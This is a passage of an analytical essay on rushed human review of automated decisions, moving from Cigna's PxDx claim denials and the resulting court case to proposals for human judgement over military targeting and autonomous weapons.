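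The 1.2 seconds is therefore a total divided by a count, like the 173 seconds per target in Iran, and not the time somebody spent looking at each case. Unlike the Iran figure, it measures working time, so a larger number of reviewers wouldn't mean that each case got more time. At that rate, 300,000 refusals took about 100 hours of doctors' time. Five minutes each would have taken 25,000 hours, the full-time work of nearly 80 doctors for the two months.

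Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive who helped create the system, told ProPublica that reviewing each refusal by hand would be an "administrative hassle" and require hiring many more doctors. Former executives estimated that processing a refusal the usual way cost up to a few hundred dollars, about as much as many of the tests themselves. Cigna had therefore been paying many small claims without review, which was a safe default for patients. The new system let the company refuse them just as cheaply. In 2014, Cigna estimated that adding one nerve test to the list would produce 17,800 more refusals a year and save about $2.4 million, or about $135 per refusal.

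Doctors also received a monthly scorecard of how many cases they had cleared. Reviewers in Gaza said their superiors judged them by output as well, and in both places the pace of review was not determined by a machine alone.

Cigna called the story "riddled with factual errors". It said that PxDx covers only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, that the review happens after treatment and so denies nobody care, and that the system automatically pays 94% of the claims it checks. Doctors can resubmit a refused claim with a corrected code, or appeal. Cigna also says the process is simple sorting and doesn't use artificial intelligence.

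If the 94% applies to the same two months, 300,000 refusals imply about five million claims, of which 4.7 million were paid without delay. That is a real benefit, and it makes the refusals look less like a blanket policy, but it doesn't show that doctors reviewed the other 6%. The reply also makes 1.2 seconds easier to defend, since comparing two codes takes very little time, but software had already compared them. The doctor was there to notice what the codes left out, which requires opening the file.

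Nick van Terheyden, a physician, received one of these refusals for a $350 vitamin D test that had found the deficiency his doctor suspected. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden had no previous record of a deficiency, though such a record would normally require a test. An independent reviewer overruled Cigna seven months after the blood test, and the company paid.

An internal Cigna document estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal. If 30,000 of the 300,000 refusals were wrong and 5% of those patients appealed successfully, appeals would correct 1,500 mistakes and leave 28,500. Resubmitted claims would reduce the remaining number, perhaps by a lot. A congressional letter to Cigna cited a different group of its refusals, about 80% of which were overturned, but ProPublica reports that those concerned approval before treatment, so the figure can't be applied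 to PxDx.

### What a judge made of it

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. Their insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide whether treatment was necessary, and Cigna argued that it had kept the promise because its doctors approved the refusals. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) rejected that reading, holding that a plan that requires a medical director's decision does not allow an algorithm to decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". The judge also reasoned that, on the patients' allegations, doctors who spend an average of 1.2 seconds on a request can't provide even the oversight of the algorithm that a state law on medical decisions would require.

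This ruling is one of the clearest judicial statements that an approval can be too quick to count, but it does not establish that the patients' allegations are true, because a judge must assume that they are at that stage. He dismissed other parts of the case, including the claim for unpaid benefits, and found that PxDx had not handled the claims of three of the six patients. In the parties' *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), Cigna's lawyers called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and said that its doctors consider the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before they sign.

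The judge could rule as he did because someone had promised in writing that a doctor would make the decision. A court would have much less basis for such a ruling under a military directive that calls for "appropriate" judgement, even if a victim's family could get the case heard.

By August 2026, two of the patients remained in the case and had not yet filed their main request to represent others, according to the *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). Cigna refused the claim of one of them, Randall Rentsch, in February 2018, and may have taken a second to decide. The court scheduled the trial for 30 November 2027, nearly ten years after that refusal.

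### Differences of kind and of degree

The time available for review differs only in degree between civilian settings and combat or policing, and that difference is often misleading. Cigna could have taken days over each claim but reportedly took about a second, while a controller with less than a minute had the lives of 71 people to consider. A long queue and a manager who counts finished cases are enough to produce hurried approval. The same pressures exist in the review of target lists and police alerts, so findings about hurried approval in civilian offices are good evidence for those settings too.

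How safe it is to wait also varies by degree, and it differs more between weapons than between armies and insurers. An air force that hurries through a list of buildings needs the same kind of justification as Cigna does for hurrying through claims.

The presence of an opponent matters more. Fraudsters lie to benefit offices and traders deceive one another, but a court or an exchange has authority over them and can reverse the result, while no authority in war can do this. An enemy will also study whatever pause, threshold or safe default a defender adopts, so people's trust in TCAS is a poor guide to how far they should trust an autonomous weapon.

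Lethal decisions also differ in kind from administrative ones, although Robodebt shows that letters from a government office can cause deaths. Officials can offer refunds and appeals to most of the people they wrong. A person on a target list normally doesn't know about the list, can't produce a payslip or a passport to contest it, and can't appeal. Only the reviewer can object on the person's behalf, and only before the strike. Police alerts fall in between, because the person is present and can speak, provided the officers listen before they use force.

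## Proposals to restore human judgement, and the case for leaving it to machines

Most proposed reforms are meant to give reviewers more time, or to move the judgement to a moment when somebody has time. Some lawyers and roboticists argue from the same evidence that machines may eventually do the job better, because tired, frightened people judge so badly in a hurry.

### Deciding before the attack

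No rule can give people more time to review the response to an incoming missile, so they have to do their thinking beforehand. Ekelhof (2018), in *Lifting the Fog of Targeting*, argues that armed forces already exercise control this way. Drawing on interviews and conversations with more than 50 military practitioners, she describes NATO targeting as a cycle of six phases. Political leaders approve broad sets of targets, and a commander turns their aims into military tasks. Staff then research, vet and rank individual targets, and planners match each one to a suitable weapon. Intelligence staff arguably do 85 to 90% of the work. Studying only the last seconds before a strike therefore misses most of the decisions through which people control it.

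The Minab strike is an awkward case for this view, since analysts had several chances over the years to correct the school's entry and missiles still hit the school. Ekelhof accepts that new technology could cause a loss of control. She also quotes US Air Force doctrine on how staff absorbed in the daily routine can slide into "blind target servicing". Even so, the database was easiest to correct in the early phases, long before anyone was in a hurry. A long process adds control only if people in the later phases can reopen earlier decisions.

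*A Human-Centric Framework* (Deveraux, 2026), a US Army War College monograph, applies similar reasoning to autonomous weapons. Trained and certified staff would plan each mission, limit the types of target and situation, and complete a checklist of restrictions. That planning would count as the human judgement that US policy requires. Deveraux argues that people are always in control of these weapons because they design them, give them missions, and choose when and where to use them. But by that definition, even a commander who launches a weapon without understanding it is in control. The checklist is the stronger part because it requires someone to write down limits that others can examine.

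Deveraux cites mines as a precedent for leaving part of a lethal decision to a device. Mines also show how a decision made in advance can go wrong. A soldier may choose the site of a minefield carefully, but the mines can still be there when farmers return. A time limit would prevent this if the weapon reliably switched itself off.

Devitt proposes a more formal way to record judgements made in advance. Her "advance control directive" works like the advance care directive that patients sign to say which treatments they would want if they became unable to decide. In it, a commander authorises what a system may do once events move too fast for people. Beforehand, the commander would rehearse with the system in a simulation slowed to human speed (or sped up, for an undersea drone that does almost nothing for weeks), consult experts and see how the system's decisions turn out. The commander would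 then accept moral and legal responsibility for the results.

Devitt argues that this preparation makes the signature meaningful. A medical directive carries more legal weight if the patient understood the options and discussed them at length with doctors. If staff show a commander only the facts that favour one answer, the commander hasn't really made the decision.

Devitt herself also raises a serious objection from medicine. Ample evidence shows that care directives often fail to affect the outcomes that matter, because illnesses develop in ways that patients didn't foresee. The problem should be worse in war, since an enemy will try to create situations that the commander didn't foresee. Devitt replies that designers can restrict a machine to a few well-understood actions, and that it won't revise the agreement. Her reply is good for a ship's missile defence but weak for a crowded street.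 She offers no test of her method, so nobody yet knows whether commanders who rehearse in slow motion write better limits.

### An hour of automatic defence

Such limits are easiest to illustrate with a ship's defence. A captain who expects an attack could sign a directive at ten o'clock that allows the ship, for one hour, to fire without further approval at incoming missiles in a 60-degree sector facing the hostile coast.

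Software can't apply the word "missile" directly, so the captain's staff translate it into measurements. A track counts as a missile if it is heading for the ship, faster than 200 metres per second and lower than 100 metres. The table shows how this definition applies to illustrative heights and speeds.

| What enters the sector, heading for the ship | Height | Speed | May the ship fire automatically? |
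|---|---|---|---|
| Sea-skimming missile | 10 m | 300 m/s | Yes |
| Airliner at cruising height | 11,000 m | 250 m/s | No, too high |
| Airliner descending after losing cabin pressure | 3,000 m | 180 m/s | No, too high and too slow |
| Airliner about to ditch in the sea | 50 m | 75 m/s | No, too slow |
| Cruising airliner that a faulty radar places near the sea | 50 m (wrong) | 250 m/s | Yes |
| Missile diving from above | 5,000 m | 600 m/s | No, too high |

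The directive protects the first three airliners without requiring anyone to recognise them in 12 seconds. It would also have excluded Iran Air 655 as a target, because the aircraft was above 12,000 feet, but only if the system used the altitude Aegis had recorded and ignored the crew's report of a descent.

The directive does not protect the airliner with the wrong recorded height, because its limits apply to the sensor readings, even when those are wrong. The sector and the time limit reduce how many aircraft are exposed to such a fault, but not the danger to each aircraft inside the sector during the permitted hour. Sixty degrees is a sixth of the circle and an hour is a twenty-fourth of the day, so if aircraft approached evenly from all directions at all hours, the directive would expose one aircraft for every 144 exposed by a permanent, all-round authorisation.

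An enemy can also exploit narrow limits, for example with the diving missile. But the crew can still shoot it down if a person approves, and they should have longer to decide. A missile at 5,000 metres comes over the radar horizon nearly 300 km away, about eight minutes before impact at that speed, although the radar may not detect it that early. The captain can therefore reserve automatic fire for low, fast threats that leave people almost no time to decide.

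The directive also has to specify what to do when sensors disagree. One radar may place a track at 50 metres and another at 3,000. Holding fire might kill 37 sailors if the track is a missile, as on the USS Stark, while firing might kill 290 people if it is an airliner, as on flight 655. If all lives count equally, firing kills fewer people on average only when the chance of a missile is above 290 ÷ 327, or about 89%. A captain who rejects this arithmetic can argue about it with a lawyer the day before.

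If authorization for an autonomous weapon expires every hour, a captain who still expects an attack will renew it. By the twentieth renewal, signing may take two seconds. The limit is useful only if someone checks what has changed before each renewal, such as whether friendly aircraft are about to return.

### Five seconds by law

In *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) asks Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. Commanders could waive the rule when a mission required it, if they notified Congress. The rule would exempt time-critical defences such as Trophy and Iron Fist, which protect vehicles from rocket-propelled grenades and anti-tank missiles, and guns that shoot down incoming rockets and shells.

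The rule would make human approval the legal default, so a force that wanted to remove the person would have to justify it. Congress would also learn from the number of waivers how often this happened. But the exemptions remove most cases where time is inherently short, and for the rest, the five-second minimum is so low that the source in Gaza who described spending 20 seconds on each target would have met it.

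ARI describes the window as the time between a machine's recommendation and the attack, so in some cases nobody would have to do anything to comply. If an aircraft needs 25 minutes to reach the target, five seconds will pass whether or not anyone looks at the recommendation. To prevent this, the law would have to require that a reviewer has the evidence on screen for those five seconds.

ARI chose five seconds from the three-to-seven-second range it draws from research on drivers. It cites *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?* (Lu, Coster and de Winter, 2017), in which 34 young adults watched animated clips of a motorway, seen from the driver's seat. Each clip lasted 1, 3, 7, 9, 12 or 20 seconds. Afterwards, they placed the surrounding cars on a plan of the road and marked which were faster or slower than their own.

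No clip lasted five seconds, so the study didn't test the proposed minimum. Participants' sense of the layout stopped improving at around 7 to 12 seconds, but their judgement of relative speeds was still improving at 20 seconds. They had unlimited time to answer, so these figures don't include the time needed to decide. An air defence operator needs to know both where an aircraft is and how it is moving, and on this evidence five seconds is too short even for judging position, the easier of the two.

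Other driving research is more favourable to the proposal. Lu and colleagues describe a simulator experiment by Mok and others in which few drivers with two seconds' warning got through a hazard safely, while drivers with five or eight seconds did considerably better. That supports allowing five seconds rather than two for avoiding a hazard. In another study they describe, drivers needed at least eight seconds to notice a hidden pedestrian hazard as reliably as when they were already driving. Deciding whether to kill someone seems closer to looking for the hidden pedestrian, since the crucial fact may not be obvious.

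ARI supports an upper limit on review time with combat research in which delays of about ten seconds in updating positions made identification worse. The source appears to be *Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification* (Bryant and Smith, 2011), a Canadian report that ARI cites on two aids for identifying friendly forces. Old position data harms decisions because soldiers may have moved. A pause for thought need not cause this problem, because the display can keep updating during the pause. The finding is a reason to keep data current, but it gives little evidence of how long a review should last.

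Any single number will also suit some people and situations badly. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* describes a set of 520 takeovers in which the average time drivers needed to take control ranged from 0.69 seconds in one study to 19.79 in another. The review recommends predicting how long a particular driver will need and adding a buffer. It warns that very long notice can make results worse, partly because drivers may mistake an early request for a false alarm. A weapons rule on this model might allow ten seconds for a lone tank in the desert and an hour for a car outside a hospital. ARI's minimum would let the armed services set longer windows like these but wouldn't require it.

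An operator can also spend a five-second delay watching the countdown without checking the target. If the weapon then fires unless somebody objects, the law will have created the short veto that Sharkey rejects. ARI wants a human in the loop, so it presumably wants the weapon to wait for approval, but the statute would have to require that. ARI concedes that time is not enough without training, well-designed screens and commanders who expect scrutiny, and that the Tornado case doesn't prove five seconds would have helped.

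Military critics can object that an enemy without such a rule would fire first. The exemptions and waivers address much of this objection, and a five-second pause hardly matters when the target is a building. The proposal therefore has little downside and is probably worth having as a ban on instant approval, but it would do little to help an analyst with 400 names to clear.

### A slower queue

Where commanders create the shortage of time, they can set a minimum time for each check and cap the number of cases to fit, so that analysts don't have to rush checks to finish the list. At 30 minutes per check, an analyst can handle 16 cases in eight hours, and 20 analysts can handle 320. If software recommends 1,000 targets a day, the commander must find another 43 analysts or leave 680 targets unreviewed.

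A cap doesn't stop someone from approving 16 cases in five minutes and resting for the remainder of the shift. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a framework for overseeing AI in software security, Ghanem (2026) suggests that supervisors detect this by comparing typical review times with the time available, tracking the length of the queue, and checking how often reviewers overrule the machine, since someone who never overrules a machine known to make mistakes is not reviewing it. Ghanem also recommends planting errors in the queue to see who catches them. The paper reports no experiment, and military targeting differs from software in important ways, but airport security services already use this method, inserting fictional weapons into X-ray images.

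Planting errors among real cases would show how often reviewers catch the machine's mistakes, a figure missing from reports on Gaza and Iran. If an analyst catches 40 of 50 planted errors, the measured catch rate is 80%, and the true rate is probably between about 67% and 89%. Planted errors also keep reviewers alert when real ones are rare. A reviewer whose machine is wrong once in 1,000 cases might go weeks without seeing a mistake, but would see one every day if supervisors planted an error in one of every 16 cases.

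Reviewers may learn to recognise the fake cases planted to test them, and a fake target that isn't caught could lead to the bombing of a real address. Supervisors can make the fakes harder to recognise by using records of past mistakes, such as the outdated entry for the school in Minab. They would also have to make the software remove every planted case before the list reaches anyone who can order an attack. A force that can't guarantee this should run the tests in exercises.

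Reviewers also need evidence that doesn't share the machine's mistakes. Ghanem expresses the point as a formula:

share of cases that are wrong and pass = machine's error rate × reviewer's miss rate + covariance

The covariance is zero if the machine and the reviewer fail independently, and positive if they tend to fail on the same cases. Suppose a machine is wrong in 10% of cases and a reviewer misses 20% of errors planted at random. If the failures are independent, 2% of all cases will be wrong and still pass. But if the reviewer checks each target in the same outdated database that caused the machine's errors, the reviewer might miss 80% of them, and 8% of all cases will be wrong and still pass. The covariance is then the difference, six percentage points.

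Checking every case against independent evidence takes staff time, and commanders may ask whether that time would be better spent on a sample. Ghanem predicts that when volumes are high, auditing a sample will catch more errors than asking people to approve every action. But in the earlier table's illustrative example of 1,000 recommendations, 100 of them wrong, reviewing every case catches more. Reviewing all 1,000 for two minutes each took 33 hours of staff time and caught 50 errors. Spending the same time on a sample of 200 cases, at ten minutes each, would catch about 16.

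Sampling can still be useful before an attack. Sixteen errors among 200 targets would give a commander good reason to suspend the whole list. Auditing a sample afterwards suits reversible actions, and Ghanem considers reversibility the most important condition, but a bombing cannot be reversed.

### When time runs out

Default refusal bars a machine from acting on cases that nobody has finished checking. In Ghanem's framework, a machine may act alone only within limits that a person has approved. Any other action must wait for approval, and if it can't wait, the machine may not take it. On a target list, a target whose review was unfinished would stay off the day's attack plan.

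Default refusal of unreviewed strikes lets real targets survive. If 680 cases go unreviewed in a day and 90% of them are valid, the force will leave 612 valid targets alone. Most buildings will still be there the next day, but a rocket launcher may be gone and could fire on a town in the meantime, so commanders should have launchers reviewed first. A crew under missile attack can't rely on default refusal and needs a decision made in advance.

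Reviewers can also defeat the rule by approving everything before the deadline. Superiors could remove one motive by not counting unfinished cases against reviewers. The software could also refuse an approval until the reviewer has opened a recent image and recorded its date. That wouldn't make anyone look carefully, but at Minab it would have put the football pitch on somebody's screen. Ghanem also proposes that reviewers record their own judgement before they see the machine's. In the alien-medicine experiment, hurried volunteers who gave their own answer first accepted bad advice less often but took 14 seconds longer per puzzle. That delay is often too long for a ship's crew, though a target analyst can easily spare the time.

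### Review after the attack

Reviewing an attack afterwards can improve later decisions, though it doesn't give anyone more time to make them. Deveraux recommends fixed procedures for reporting and investigating unintended attacks by autonomous weapons, and for sharing the lessons with developers and trainers as well as commanders. One option is a database of mishaps like the one the US military keeps for aviation safety. For cases reviewed by people, it would need to record what the screen showed, when the reviewer opened the case, which evidence they opened and what they decided. It should also include attacks that reviewers stopped.

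Corrections made in a hurry can introduce new mistakes. After the Tornado shoot-down in March 2003, the US Army had Patriot crews keep their launchers on standby, so that firing would require a deliberate human step. Eleven days later, a Patriot tactical director ordered launchers to be ready. He meant only to prepare, but the order automatically started the engagement that killed the American F/A-18 pilot. ARI takes this account from Hawley, who writes that the director either didn't know what the order would do or forgot in the heat of the moment. The Army had added a human step without making sure that crews understood it.

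Investigations can also take too long to keep up with a fast campaign. At the early pace in Iran, about 500 targets a day, a 30-day inquiry would finish after another 15,000 strikes. Commanders could suspend similar strikes when a serious error was discovered, as aviation authorities sometimes ground a type of aircraft after a crash. But the armed force usually controls the evidence and may prefer to keep it secret, as the unpublished Minab report illustrates. Sending the logs automatically to an inspector outside the chain of command would make the evidence harder to conceal.

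Investigations can also lead to compensation. In 1996, the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranians killed on flight 655, nearly eight years after their deaths. Payments and apologies matter to survivors, and a commander who expects to answer for mistakes may take more care. But an investigation can't reverse a death, so it is a poor substitute for checking the target first.

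### Why machines might comply with the law better

All these proposals assume that people will use extra time well. Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, has long argued that machines could eventually behave more ethically than soldiers in some situations. A robot doesn't need to protect itself, so it can hold fire until it is more certain of the target. It also needn't force new facts to fit what it expects. Arkin cites the case of the Vincennes, where Navy specialists suspected this error, known as "scenario fulfillment".

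In *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, the international lawyer Kevin Jon Heller argues that critics compare machines with an ideal soldier who perceives accurately and stays calm. Real soldiers have cognitive and social biases, physical limits, and emotions such as fear and anger, all of which distort their decisions in combat. Training has had little success in removing the biases. Heller concludes that autonomous weapons will eventually comply with the laws of war better than people do. He would replace meaningful human control with "meaningful human certification", in which people make the main judgement before the weapon is used.

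Deptula makes a more cautious case in *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons*. He thinks well-designed weapons can improve compliance with the laws of war when experienced operators use them with suitable controls. On this view, people must still decide carefully where to send the weapons.

The accident record supports Heller's account of human weakness. The Vincennes crew trusted a colleague's false report over a correct computer record. But the Patriot's computer classified two friendly aircraft as missiles, so a fully automatic Patriot would have made the same mistakes with no one to object. The second half of Heller's argument is a forecast about future machines, and evidence of human bias can't show how often those machines will be wrong.

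In their reply to Heller, *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, Schwarz and Renic (2025) object that he compares real people with an imagined, perfectly rational machine. Actual systems learn from incomplete or unsuitable data. They also operate in organisations that want speed, where a person may have to authorise as many as 80 targets an hour, or one every 45 seconds. This is a good criticism of claims about present weapons, but it is weaker against Heller's prediction, since designers may improve both the data and the machines.

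A machine lacks reluctance as well as anger. *Crimes of Dispassion* argues that some of history's worst episodes, including genocide, involved systematic violence. In reply to a similar objection, Heller argues that stress and anger do more harm in combat than compassion does good. Both could be right about different situations. A machine might avoid a mistake that a frightened soldier would make at a checkpoint, but it would also carry out an unlawful order that some soldiers would refuse.

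### Whether a person must decide

Some opponents would reject these weapons even if they made fewer mistakes. Christof Heyns, a former UN expert on unlawful killings, held that a machine can't do justice to the gravity of killing. He wrote that a human being should "decide afresh whether to cross that threshold" each time. Heller answers that the machine doesn't decide anything but follows rules that people have written, so the people who chose its targets have decided to kill.

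Schwarz and Renic agree that machines don't decide as humans do, but they draw the opposite conclusion. The person who programs a weapon can't know each target it will attack, so choosing a category of target is different from deciding days later to kill a particular man, who may by then have changed sides or be trying to surrender. Heller's answer works better for a weapon that attacks one known radar within ten minutes than for one that searches a city for a week.

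Heyns's standard is also hard for people to meet. An analyst who approves 80 targets an hour hardly decides afresh about each life. Anyone who rejects autonomous weapons on this ground should object to such approvals too. The standard has little bearing on defence systems that only intercept missiles, since these systems aren't meant to kill anyone, though they may still put an airliner at risk.

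The dispute is about whether a killing without human judgement is wrong in itself. If, for example, human reviewers caused 20 wrongful deaths in a campaign and a machine would have caused ten, Heyns's rule would lead to ten more deaths. Heller thinks that is a decisive reason to reject the rule. A defender could reply that societies refuse some efficient practices regardless of their benefits, or could accept machines only when the difference is very large. Heller concedes that a more persuasive objection is that wars with fewer casualties may become easier to start. A similar worry is that police with armed robots would use force more often.

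Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, describes a failure of human judgement when he was leading a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in August 2009. The platoon was 20 hours into a 27-hour firefight when intercepted radio messages indicated that the enemy was closing in. His snipers reported movement and his machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire, but they hit the wrong location and wounded two Rangers, one of whom nearly lost his sight. Ramos immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his.

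The story would fit in Heller's article, since a tired leader in danger trusts several reports that seem to agree. But Ramos wants a person to make the decision. He thinks AI that combined the sensor data and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome, but that ground combat requires understanding intent. A child crouching by a road may be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb. In his view, more data and computing power won't give a machine that understanding.

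One firefight can't settle the question, and later tests could overturn Ramos's claim about the limits of computing. His account is better evidence of what a reviewer needs. A few more seconds with the same reports would probably have made him more confident, and a machine relying on those reports could have made the same mistake. A separate record of where his own Rangers were might have prevented the mistake in either case.

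Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work in the open ocean, at high altitude and in structured airspace, where there is less to confuse them. The shoot-downs by the Vincennes and the Gettysburg suggest that this is true at sea only when few friendly or civilian aircraft are nearby. A captain would therefore need to know the air traffic as well as the location before relying on such weapons there.

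### What a fair comparison would require

To test Heller's prediction, researchers would have to give the same cases to people alone, machines alone, and people reviewing a machine's advice. They would need to know the right answer in each case and count both wrongful attacks and missed threats, because counting only wrongful attacks would favor a weapon that never fires. They should also vary the time limit. A machine might do better than reviewers who have 20 seconds but worse than the same reviewers with ten minutes, in which case commanders could save lives by giving reviewers more time.

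These trials would have to be large if errors are rare. If people wrongly attack in 1% of cases and a machine in 0.5%, a study would need to test each on roughly 4,700 cases to have a good chance of detecting the difference. A machine that makes no errors in 3,000 independent cases probably has an error rate below one in 1,000, but only under conditions like those tested. Testers would therefore have to include bad weather, unfamiliar places, people trying to surrender and enemies trying to fool the sensors.

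An average error rate could still hide a serious fault. People and machines might each make 100 mistakes in 10,000 decisions. The people's mistakes would probably be scattered among many crews, while copies of the same software might make all 100 in one afternoon by misidentifying one model of ambulance. Researchers should therefore publish error rates by target type and location, and report how often errors occur together.

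ARI's second proposal would supply some of this information by requiring a company, before winning a contract, to document its system's training data, the conditions in which it had worked, its known failures and the uses for which it was unsuitable. Comparable information about human reviewers is harder to get, because armed forces rarely publish how long reviewers took, how many wrong recommendations they caught or how many good ones they rejected. Until they do, neither side of the debate can show whether a machine makes fewer mistakes than the people it would replace.
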